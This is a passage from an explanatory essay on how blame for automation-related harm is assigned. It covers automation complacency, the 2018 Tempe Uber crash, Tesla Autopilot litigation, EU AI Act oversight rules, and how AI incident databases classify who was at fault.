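Halving the error rate makes patients less safe, because the share of errors that the nurse misses triples, from 20 to 60 percent. At 0.1 percent, patients are much safer than at the start, but the nurse now misses four errors out of five. An investigator examining her record after one of those 80 failures would probably think her worse at her job than the nurse in the first row, although they may be the same person.

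*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) traces the problem back to a 1983 description by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. A company automates a job because the machine is cheaper or more reliable than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine is working. The operator has to be skilled enough to know what to look for and to take over.

### Whether "complacency" explains anything

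Two decades earlier, in *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) had used complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday explanation that researchers mistake for a scientific one. They objected that the word replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into things that can be measured. The explanation is also circular, since a nurse is said to have missed an error because she was complacent, and the evidence that she was complacent is that she missed it. No evidence could prove the explanation wrong, and people can easily stretch it to situations it was never meant to cover. They wanted researchers to focus less on inferred states of mind and more on what people do.

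Their objection is strongest against definitions that refer to attitude. One NASA report defines complacency as "self-satisfaction" that can lead to poor vigilance. An investigator can rarely observe self-satisfaction in someone after an accident, and the word is plainly a criticism.

Defenders of similar concepts, such as trust in automation and mental workload, reply that researchers can measure them through behaviour, bodily signals and questionnaires, separately from whether the person succeeded at the task. The 1993 experiment supports a similar reply for complacency. When the researchers changed the pattern of the machine's reliability, the detection rate also changed, though it might not have.

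Unlike an experimenter, who can compare groups, an investigator usually has one person and one miss. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a miss alone doesn't establish complacency, because even somebody who divided their attention perfectly would miss some failures. To show that the nurse was complacent, an investigator would need evidence that she checked less often or less closely than a good monitor would have in her place. That would be difficult to establish when she had 90 seconds for each conversation. "Complacency" can fairly describe a pattern across many people, but it is a weak explanation of a single accident unless somebody recorded what the person was looking at.

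### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, employed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, and a camera recorded where she was looking. The details below come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

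The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it ignored her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it never predicted her path correctly. Uber had not built it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software identified an imminent collision. Uber had designed it to then hold off hard braking for one second, in case of a false alarm, and to leave the emergency to the operator. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because of possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

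Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up with one second left. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction at the time. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

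Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. After installing a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, it gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Uber's cameras recorded the operators, and although supervisors rarely watched the recordings, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and nobody had reprimanded her.

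The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency, and it attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs were further factors.

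The difference between the parties was sharper in criminal law. In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable as a company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, long after Uber had settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the *Arizona State Law Journal*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

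### Cause and contributor

The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. But many readers will take "probable cause" to mean "mainly at fault". Vasquez's distraction and Uber's decisions were both causes of the crash, but that alone doesn't show who was more at fault.

So the ranking must rest on other facts, namely that Vasquez's failure came last, that she broke a rule she knew about, and that she was filmed doing it. These facts make a person easier to single out, but they don't show who could most easily have prevented the death. Uber had decided to drop the second operator about five months earlier, and the news had no footage of that decision to show.

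There is still a good argument that Vasquez deserves the most blame. The television show had been streaming since before the trip began, so her inattention was not the gradual decline that Mackworth measured. On an earlier pass through the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, which the NTSB called deliberate. A monitor who had tried to watch the road and lost concentration would have a much better excuse.

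The argument for putting Uber first starts from the same finding. The NTSB also called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and noted that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. A company should plan for typical effects, and Uber had 18 warnings in its own recordings, which it rarely checked. Its operators were supposed to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, which Hollnagel and Dekker would call work-as-imagined, as opposed to work-as-done.

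Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, applied the word "complacency" to both Vasquez and Uber in a separate statement. Vasquez had made the trip 73 times without a crash, and Uber had dropped the second observer because everything was going so well. The definition fits the company at least as well as it fits the operator, because Uber reduced its monitoring of a system that usually worked.

The order of the two parties makes sense as a judgement about whose conduct was worse that night, but it is a poor guide to prevention. The NTSB addressed its six recommendations to the federal road safety regulator, Arizona, an association of state vehicle administrators and Uber, and in none of them did it ask operators to behave better. By the time Uber resumed testing, it had put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sends an alert when the operator looks away for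 several seconds.

### The moral crumple zone

Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the backup driver might face charges. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) treats this as a recent example of an old pattern, in which the nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

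Her earliest detailed case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps that would have cooled the reactor, because they believed it had too much water. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, and the operators estimated it from a tank that stayed misleadingly full. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the filters where the accident began.

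The other is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. News reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion, but Elish describes how the aircraft added to it. The nose rose so far that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts, but not yet on this aircraft.

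Elish argues that the rules encourage this way of assigning blame. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. Regulators also certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the software has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be said to have failed.

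Elish doesn't think every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses after technicians entered commands too quickly, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and because the technicians' only sign of a malfunction was patients reporting pain. Operators are most likely to be blamed when the accident is sudden and famous, and when they could see some of what was going wrong.

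The idea has limits, some of which Elish acknowledges. She writes about public perceptions, mostly American ones, and leaves legal liability aside. She accepts that the operators' actions contributed to these accidents and that automation has made flying much safer. Her evidence is a few well-known cases and their press coverage, which can show that operators sometimes absorb too much blame but not how often. She also doesn't specify how little control a person must have had for the idea to apply.

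That gap matters for Vasquez, who fits the idea less well than the Air France pilots do. No misleading display caused her to look at her phone, and she probably had time to prevent the crash. But her job fits the idea well, because Uber's safety case relied on a kind of attention that people can't reliably sustain. By contrast, according to Elish, Google had changed its self-driving programme after deciding that it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control back to a human in difficult situations.

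### Tesla's complacent drivers

Vasquez was an employee with three weeks of training. Tesla gave a similar job to its customers. When it released its Autosteer software in 2015, Elon Musk said it was almost good enough for drivers to take their hands off the wheel, but that they could not abdicate responsibility and had to stay engaged.

In May 2016, Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, when his Tesla Model S, running on Autopilot, drove into the side of a truck crossing the highway. The NTSB included his inattention and overreliance on automation in the probable cause. The sociologist Jack Stilgoe studied the aftermath in *Machine Learning, Social Learning and the Governance of Self-Driving Cars*. He argued that "self-driving" cars are misnamed because they depend on people and surroundings, and that societies should learn from crashes how to govern the technology. According to Elish's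 summary, he found that both Tesla and the NTSB pushed responsibility onto drivers, and he concluded that blaming human deficits has been common in the development of these cars.

This is somewhat harsh on the NTSB, which also found that Autopilot's design had let Brown disengage from driving for long periods. The board asked six carmakers to find better ways of sensing whether drivers were paying attention. In 2020 its chairman said that Tesla was the only one of the six that had not replied.

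On a call with investors in May 2018, Musk said that serious Autopilot crashes almost always involved experienced users, and that the issue was more one of complacency because people got too used to the system. His explanation is close to what Parasuraman and Manzey found, but it is a bad defence. If experienced customers predictably stop watching, their inattention is a known property of the car and driver together, and the company that sells the car is the one that can design for it. A plaintiff could cite Musk's statement as clear evidence that Tesla foresaw the problem.

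### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing next to it. The crash killed her and seriously injured him. McGee later testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to brake for an obstacle.

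Benavides's family and Angulo settled with McGee and took Tesla to trial in federal court in Miami. They argued that Tesla should not have let drivers use Autopilot on a road it was not designed for, that the system did too little to keep them attentive, and that Tesla's marketing had oversold it. In August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. It valued the losses at $129 million and added punitive damages.

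| | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| McGee's share of the losses (not payable by Tesla) | 67% × $129 million | $86.4 million |
| Tesla's share of the losses | 33% × $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | Not divided | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | $42.6 million + $200 million | $242.6 million |

Tesla saved $1.29 million for each percentage point of fault its lawyers could shift to McGee. But more than four fifths of the award against Tesla is punitive damages, which the jurors did not reduce to reflect McGee's share of the fault. They could find him twice as much at fault as Tesla and still find Tesla's conduct bad enough to punish. Like the NTSB in Tempe, they ranked the human monitor's fault above the company's, but this time the decision cost the company a great deal.

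In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict and refused Tesla a new trial. Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, is pending.

Tesla's main factual argument is that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. If so, the plaintiffs' best answer is that the danger began earlier, when the car let him engage Autopilot on that road. If it had refused, McGee would have been steering for himself and might not have bent down to look for a phone. Nobody can be sure of that, since people also reach for phones in cars with no automation, and this seems to be the hardest question in the case. The research on complacency makes the plaintiffs' story plausible but can't establish what McGee would have done.

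Tesla and its supporters also argue on principle that carmakers are not insurers against reckless driving. Tesla warned that the verdict would set back car safety, because a company that expects to pay whenever a driver misuses an imperfect aid may not offer one. That worry is reasonable, especially with punitive damages this large, and driver assistance does prevent some crashes. But the jury charged Tesla for a third of the $129 million, whereas an insurer would have paid all of it. The principle also applies only if the driver's recklessness had nothing to do with the product, which was what the jury had to decide.

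### Laws that require a human overseer

Lawmakers who worry about AI errors often require a person to oversee the system, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. The provider must design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it, understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The provider must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

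Awareness is a weak remedy for this problem. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. Their finding also casts some doubt on one of the Act's stricter rules. The rule generally requires two people to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anybody acts on it, but the second person helps only if they actually check the match.

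Ben Green made a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 such policies. He argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty systems look acceptable while shifting responsibility onto front-line staff. The methotrexate case would support his argument if the clinic had hired the nurse to satisfy a regulator and then given her 300 conversations a shift.

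The AI Act doesn't require that outcome. It places its oversight duties on the provider and the deployer and doesn't make the overseer personally liable. A regulator could decide that 90 seconds a conversation is not effective oversight and fine the clinic. The risk lies in how companies comply, because documenting that a nurse was on duty is much easier than documenting that she could have caught the error.

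Regulators could ask for evidence of the second kind. Airport security agencies project false images of weapons onto baggage screeners' X-ray screens and record how many they spot. The clinic could slip a few dangerous answers into the nurse's queue each week, without sending them to patients, and count how many she stops. These planted errors should also help the nurse by making failures less rare. Research cited by the NTSB found that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. If several competent nurses missed most of the planted errors, the clinic would learn, before anyone was harmed, that its safeguard did not work, and could not easily blame the nurse afterwards.

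## How incident databases record who was at fault

Few organisations test their human monitors with planted errors, so researchers studying how AI systems hurt people mostly rely on harms that have already made the news. One of the main collections, the AI Incident Database (AIID), held 1,339 incidents when Ibrahim and colleagues searched it for overreliance. Different researchers have used such records to argue that most harms come from users, from the AI itself, or from bad decisions by companies. These findings depend heavily on how someone chose to sort the incidents.

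### From news report to database entry

Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, to the AIID. An editor then decides whether it describes a new incident or adds to an existing one. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives editors five tests. The report must describe a specific event, identify an AI system, and show actual harm or a near miss. The evidence must be adequate, and the harm must be one that probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI. If the report passes, the editor writes a short, neutral description and fills in four fields: the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the harmed or nearly harmed parties, and the systems involved.

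The AI Incident Database's *About* page lists only two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor, who also wrote the guide. Atherton has contributed 902 new incidents, and the next named contributor has 93, so what Atherton reads and how he describes it affect a large part of the evidence.

None of the four fields is specifically for users. Users can be listed as harmed parties, but also as deployers, because the guide defines a deployer as anyone who "selected, operated, implemented, authorized, or intentionally used" the system. In the methotrexate case, an editor would probably enter the outside company as developer, the clinic as deployer and the patient as the harmed party. But the patient used the chatbot intentionally, and the nurse arguably helped to operate it, so under that definition the editor could list both as deployers too. None of the fields would show that the nurse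 had 90 seconds for each conversation.

The broad definition matters most for crime. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) recounts an incident in which scammers allegedly used AI-altered pictures to convince a French interior decorator that she was in a relationship with Brad Pitt, and she sent them $850,000. Under the guide, the scammers are the deployers. If no report names the image tool, the editor must not guess who made it, and can at most enter a general class such as "generative AI developers". This is fair to companies, since a guess could accuse the wrong one. But an entry based on such reports shows the criminal's part and leaves the developer unnamed unless somebody traces the tool.

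A search for deployers therefore returns hospitals and police forces alongside fraudsters. Even the developer field can contain wrongdoers who may have built nothing. In its entry for an alleged disinformation campaign during the 2024 American election, the AI Incident Database lists the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, as both developer and deployer. A count of developers meant to show how often AI companies cause harm would also include the GRU.

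The entry rules also affect how careful users appear to be. A wrong chatbot answer that nobody relies on usually doesn't count as an incident, and neither does an invented citation that a lawyer catches in a private draft. Suppose 1,000 people get the same wrong answer about a drug, and 990 check it while 10 follow it. The database can include only those 10 cases. A researcher who searches these entries for overreliance will find plenty, even if nearly all users were careful.

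Atherton and McGregor warn that an "implicated" system need not be solely responsible, and that a company's high incident count may reflect a wide range of products or past tagging habits. They also say that incident counts don't give safety rates without data on how much people used each system.

### Who did it in Almendralejo?

In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes, which spread through messaging groups. The case is in the AIID, and the main classification schemes differ on who was at fault.

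The causal taxonomy in the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), classifies AI risks by whether a human or an AI was the main cause, whether the outcome was intended, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. It would classify the Almendralejo case as human, intentional and post-deployment. That seems to describe the students, but "human" also covers a developer who chose poor training data or designed something malicious. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* adds a confidence rating for each classification, but the rating cannot show which of these people "human" refers to.

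The AI Incident Database gives totals for 988 incidents classified in this way. AI was the main cause in 699 and a human in 281. The risk arose after deployment in 958 incidents, or 97 percent. Such a high share is almost inevitable in a collection of news stories, because a product usually has to be in use before it hurts anybody. In principle a coder could classify a harm from faulty programming as pre-deployment, but only 22 incidents have that label. The "timing" category will therefore rarely reflect a dangerous design choice that a company made two years before an accident.

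The totals also imply that at least 127 incidents combine an intentional outcome with AI as the main cause, since coders marked 416 incidents as intentional but named a human as the main cause in only 281 and chose "other" in 8. These entries may arise because the taxonomy calls an outcome intentional if it is the expected result of pursuing a goal. Somebody presumably had that goal, but the "entity" column doesn't identify them.

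*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) separates developers from users more carefully. Hoffmann, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorted incidents into six mechanisms. Three are intentional: harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", where a working system does damage because it doesn't suit its surroundings. Harm by design differs from misuse in that the developer, not just the user, intends harm. Hoffmann puts apps made for producing fake nudes under harm by design, which makes the app's developer a culprit in the Almendralejo case alongside the students.

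The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI incidents monitor that gathers news stories automatically. Its definition of an incident covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system, and an event can qualify without anyone deciding which of these was to blame. The monitor sorts events by categories such as industry, type of harm and people affected, so a search could return Almendralejo as a case of harm to children without showing who was at fault.

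| Scheme | How Almendralejo fits | Apparent culprit |
|---|---|---|
| AIID fields, as of March 2025 | Developer and deployer both unknown | Nobody |
| AIID fields, under the 2026 guide | Students as deployers | The students |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Human, intentional, post-deployment | A human, probably the students |
| CSET mechanisms | Harm by design | The app's developer and the students |
| OECD monitor | Harm to children | Nobody |

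Hoffmann's distinction is the most useful here, but it requires facts that news stories often lack. When she classified a random sample of 200 AIID incidents, she could not tell in 48 of them whether somebody had misused an ordinary tool or used one built to do harm, and therefore whether the developer shared the user's intentions.

Another of Hoffmann's headings, "failures of human oversight", seems to blame the person watching, but her examples mostly don't, so counting her headings without reading her explanations would be misleading. In one example, a testing company used voice recognition to catch people who took English tests on behalf of visa applicants to Britain. The software flagged 97 percent of recordings as suspicious. Two staff members had to agree before the company declared a result invalid, and they did so for more than half of the flagged tests. The government then cancelled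 visas and began deportations. A reviewer listening to one recording might not notice anything strange, but a manager who looked at the overall rate should have. Hoffmann also cites federal investigators, who found that carmakers' inappropriate design choices were partly responsible for drivers' automation complacency.

### Whether users cause most of the harm

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) is the study most likely to suggest that users are the main problem. It covered 499 incidents, coded by hand, from the AIID and a similar collection called AIAAIC. An incident could have several causes. The study found failures in the use of the system in 301 incidents, or 60 percent, compared with 118 for development and evaluation, 112 for design and 9 for release. It recommended prioritising non-technical measures centred on responsible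 use, including public disclosures and AI literacy.

AI literacy is a reasonable remedy for some of these failures, but not for most of them. In 198 incidents the failure was malicious use, often with deepfakes, and a fraudster who clones an executive's voice already understands the technology well. In 23 it was "improper use", where somebody uses AI for professional work and doesn't review the output properly. Those 23 are a much better measure of what teaching users might prevent than the 301. Li and colleagues also propose measures against malicious use, such as tracking where synthetic content came from, and they criticise regulation that allows people to build tools for abuse.

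Li and colleagues' coding rule also favours finding fault with users. They looked for the technical or user issue that contributed "most proximally" to each harm, and users usually act after developers have finished. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected to this emphasis on the last step. Li and colleagues counted fake pornography as malicious use even when the tool's maker had built it for that purpose, whereas Hoffmann's scheme would count the developer as a culprit in some of those cases. Meta helped to fund the study, but the researchers published their coded data, so anyone who suspects bias can recode it.

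Some of this result is surely real. Generative AI has made impersonation easier, and any sensible scheme would classify using it to steal money as malicious. In a 2024 study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, Velázquez and colleagues found that most harms were not malicious and mostly affected the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference between those findings and their own to generative AI. They may be right, but Velázquez and colleagues also used language models to classify incidents, and nobody seems to have classified both sets by the same rules.

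Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, reached a very different conclusion about children. They collected 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed a minor or plausibly could have, and gave each a single primary cause, choosing the most proximal one as Li and colleagues did. But they attributed 779 incidents, or 59 percent, to human, organisational and deployment failures, and only 297 to misuse. The most common cause, with 398 incidents, was breaking the norms of a setting. For example, Snap put a chatbot into an app popular with teenagers, and the chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

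Coders who look for the last step therefore don't always blame the user. The result also depends on which steps they have categories for. Li and colleagues had no category for releasing a product into an unsuitable setting, and the nearest one, failing to anticipate a plausible use, covered six incidents. Jiao and colleagues did have a category for unsuitable releases and used it very often. They recommended that companies switch off risky features for minors by default. In both studies the recommendations fit the largest categories, which were partly a result of how the researchers had chosen to classify incidents.

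The studies also drew on different incidents. The OECD's monitor supplied 1,143 of the 1,331 child-related cases, while Li and colleagues had rejected that monitor because nobody reviews its entries by hand and its definition of an incident is broader. Jiao and colleagues call their findings on causes provisional. Two coders working independently reached an agreement score of 0.67 before they settled their differences. A score of 1 is perfect, and researchers normally want at least 0.8 for firm conclusions. The coders had particular trouble telling improper use from malicious use, the distinction that matters most when deciding how much to blame a user.

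The choice of which incidents to study can largely determine who appears to be at fault. In *Who Is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), Hilda Hadan and colleagues analysed 202 privacy and ethics incidents and traced many of them to poor organisational decisions and failure to comply with the law. Privacy incidents often involve a company collecting or leaking data about people who did nothing to cause the harm, so a study of such incidents is unlikely to find users mainly at fault.

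### Counting the four words

The studies define the terms too differently for anyone to rank the four frames precisely, but a rough comparison is possible.

| Source | Misuse | Overreliance | Addiction | Automation complacency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, MIT domains (988 incidents) | 283 | About 40 at most | No separate count | No separate count |
| Li and colleagues (499) | 198 malicious, 23 improper | 1 | 1 | No separate count |
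| Ibrahim and colleagues (1,339) | Excluded | 147 | No separate count | Included in overreliance |
| Jiao and colleagues (1,331) | 228 malicious | 146, merged with misleading design | 79 | No separate count |

Misuse is the most common category wherever researchers count it. It probably also gets more than its share of coverage, because deepfakes of celebrities make good news stories.

Figures for overreliance range from 1 incident in 499 to 11 percent. Li and colleagues' single case is misleading because they treated overreliance as a kind of harm, meaning dependence on AI, rather than a cause. When lawyers filed invented citations, Li and colleagues recorded the causes as hallucination and improper use. Ibrahim and colleagues would call the same conduct overreliance. The MIT scheme includes "overreliance and unsafe use" in a domain called human-computer interaction. The five largest domains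 account for 948 of the 988 incidents, leaving 40 for human-computer interaction and socioeconomic harms together. A coder who files an invented citation under "false or misleading information", which has 105 incidents, blames the output, whereas filing it under overreliance would blame the lawyer for believing it.

Ibrahim and colleagues found more cases of overreliance because they searched for them specifically. They gave three language models the title and description of each incident and asked whether it involved overreliance, counting only unanimous answers. The instructions listed users who "blindly followed AI recommendations" and people who became inattentive because they trusted the automation. Neither the instructions nor the researchers' definition mentioned the product's role. The models could seldom have judged that role from descriptions of around 500 characters.

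One of the researchers then labelled 100 incidents without seeing the models' answers. The researcher agreed with about 70 percent of the models' positive labels, which suggests that about 44 of the 147 were mistakes, but also found overreliance in 11 of the 63 incidents that the models had labelled negative. If the same share of negative labels was wrong across the database, the researcher would have found roughly 310 incidents of overreliance, about twice the published number. This is only a rough estimate, especially as half the sample is positive according to the paper's description but 37 percent is positive according to its results table. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend using their labels only to describe trends.

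Jiao and colleagues put the user's error and the product's design in one category, "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design", where anthropomorphic means humanlike. It has 146 incidents, almost the same share as Ibrahim and colleagues' 147, but this is a coincidence because the researchers were counting different things. Jiao and colleagues used the category for the death of Sewell Setzer, the boy who became attached to a Character.AI chatbot. Merging the two causes makes sense when a child trusts a machine because somebody designed it to seem trustworthy. But nobody can use the merged figure to work out how often children rely too much on a well-designed product, or how often a badly designed one misleads a careful child.

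The 79 incidents of addiction or compulsive use don't include Sewell's case, even though his mother claimed that the company kept children hooked. The researchers could record only one harm to the individual for each incident, and for his they chose loss of life.

A more general reason addiction is rare in these collections is that they record events, and compulsive use builds up over months. Li and colleagues say that cumulative harms such as psychological addiction are unlikely to appear in their data, and Hoffmann leaves out the effects of AI companions on relationships because they rarely occur as single incidents. Someone who talks to a chatbot until three every morning and slowly loses touch with friends will probably never enter a database unless they die or sue, which creates a date and a news story. A low count for addiction is therefore almost no evidence that addiction is uncommon.

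### What companies said afterwards

If companies habitually blame users, their public statements should show it. Since 2023, AIID editors have tagged some reports as "responses", a label originally meant for official statements from the developer or deployer. Richards and colleagues analysed the database as of March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, covering 48 incidents, but only five of those reports were official statements that a company had volunteered. The rest recorded what victims, lawmakers and others did, or what a company told a journalist who asked.

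Richards and colleagues write that companies answering such questions often blamed a third party or the user. They don't say how often, and neither of their two examples concerns an individual user. When critics accused *Sports Illustrated* of publishing AI-written articles under invented names, its publisher said a supplier had given assurances that humans wrote them. The maker of a hospital alarm for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, responded to reports of high error rates by saying customers could adapt the model to their own practice. This is decent evidence that companies blame others, but weaker evidence that they blame users.

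One of the five official statements came from Knightscope, whose security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy in a Californian shopping centre in 2016. In the report, excerpted by the AI Incident Database, the company said that its robots had covered 25,000 miles without a reported incident and that the boy had run backwards into the machine. This is an extreme example of blaming the victim, but it is only one case.

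A company may publish a long explanation on its own website, but the database will include it only if somebody submits it and an editor tags it. The small number of official statements in the database therefore doesn't show that companies stay silent.

Richards and colleagues also conclude that knowing who was responsible doesn't bring more accountability. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4 percent of the database but 29 percent of the incidents with responses. However, the "response" tag had come to cover anybody's reaction, so the second figure mostly measures public outcry. The circulation of fake nudes at a New Jersey high school produced 21 "responses", including parents' meetings and proposed laws, yet no company was held accountable.

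Journalists don't always blame the nearest human either. When a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, one journalist asked why Tesla was allowed to offer an unfinished system. Richards and colleagues contrast this with the pattern Elish described, and suggest that crashes into emergency vehicles draw more criticism of the company.

### Mandatory reports and investigations

A journalist can rarely demand a company's test results or records of how its system behaved, but a regulator often can. Hoffmann therefore wants governments to require companies to report AI incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) would include events that nearly cause harm in incident reporting, because they could reveal a design problem before anyone is hurt.

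The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers normally have 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 if somebody has died. They must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. A separate rule requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, so the Act can also cover some chatbot cases outside the high-risk category.

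These rules could uncover design causes that news stories miss, but the provider investigates first. A company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to write "user error" if it plausibly can. The reports also go to regulators rather than a public database, so outsiders can't easily check whether companies blame users too much.

Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes if a driver-assistance system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. According to Hoffmann, NHTSA found many crashes in which Autopilot had handed control to the driver less than a second before the collision. A form that recorded only who was driving at the moment of impact would name the human in all of these crashes.

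Regulators can also see patterns that a single crash doesn't reveal. With hundreds of crashes to review, they can reasonably ask why so many drivers looked away, instead of only noting that one did. Richards and colleagues found 41 Tesla crashes in the AIID group they examined, whereas NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which somebody had alleged that Autopilot was on. In 2024 the agency concluded that Tesla had a weak system for keeping drivers engaged and permissive rules about where drivers could use Autopilot.

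The crash reports that carmakers send to NHTSA also have gaps. Carmakers whose vehicles send back more data learn about more crashes, so they may look worse than rivals that collect less. The reports don't include the miles driven, and Tesla has asked NHTSA to keep its written accounts of crashes confidential. In 2025 the agency also stopped requiring reports of some less serious driver-assistance crashes.

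Aviation-style investigators can look furthest into design because they can examine the machine, interview managers and obtain internal documents. According to the AI Incident Database, which took its inspiration from this system, aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. But the database adopted only the shared archive, not the investigators who fill it. The Tempe crash is an exception. Richards and colleagues point out that Carl Macrae could draw 24 sources of risk from the public record of that accident, including organisational and cultural ones, because official investigators had already done the work. Most AI incidents leave no comparable record. Investigating every faulty chatbot answer this way would be far too expensive, but investigating deaths seems affordable.

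Confidential reporting, a cheaper part of the aviation system, may suit AI better. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers about mistakes and near misses, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Under a similar scheme, the nurse in the methotrexate case could report in her first week that nobody can properly check 300 conversations in a shift. The AIID would normally have no entry until a patient was harmed or nearly harmed.

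## How liability law turns a frame into shares of damages

An editor at the AI Incident Database can list a developer, a clinic and a patient without ranking them. But if the methotrexate patient sues, a jury may have to assign each of them a percentage of the fault, which a judge then uses to calculate damages. The lawyers will argue under tort law, the rules on compensation for wrongful injury. Each harm frame has an older counterpart there, so the lawyers may never use the words "overreliance" or "complacency".

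| Frame | What the defendant argues | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The victim, or a criminal, used the product in a way nobody could expect | Foreseeable misuse does not excuse a defective design |
| Overreliance | The victim was careless and had been warned | A warning does not excuse a danger that the maker could reasonably have designed out |
| Addiction | The victim knew the risk and accepted it | The choice must have been informed and free |
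| Automation complacency | The human monitor was negligent | The monitor's employer usually pays, and a foreseeable lapse does not clear the developer |

American tort law is mostly state law, so the details vary.

### What each defence requires

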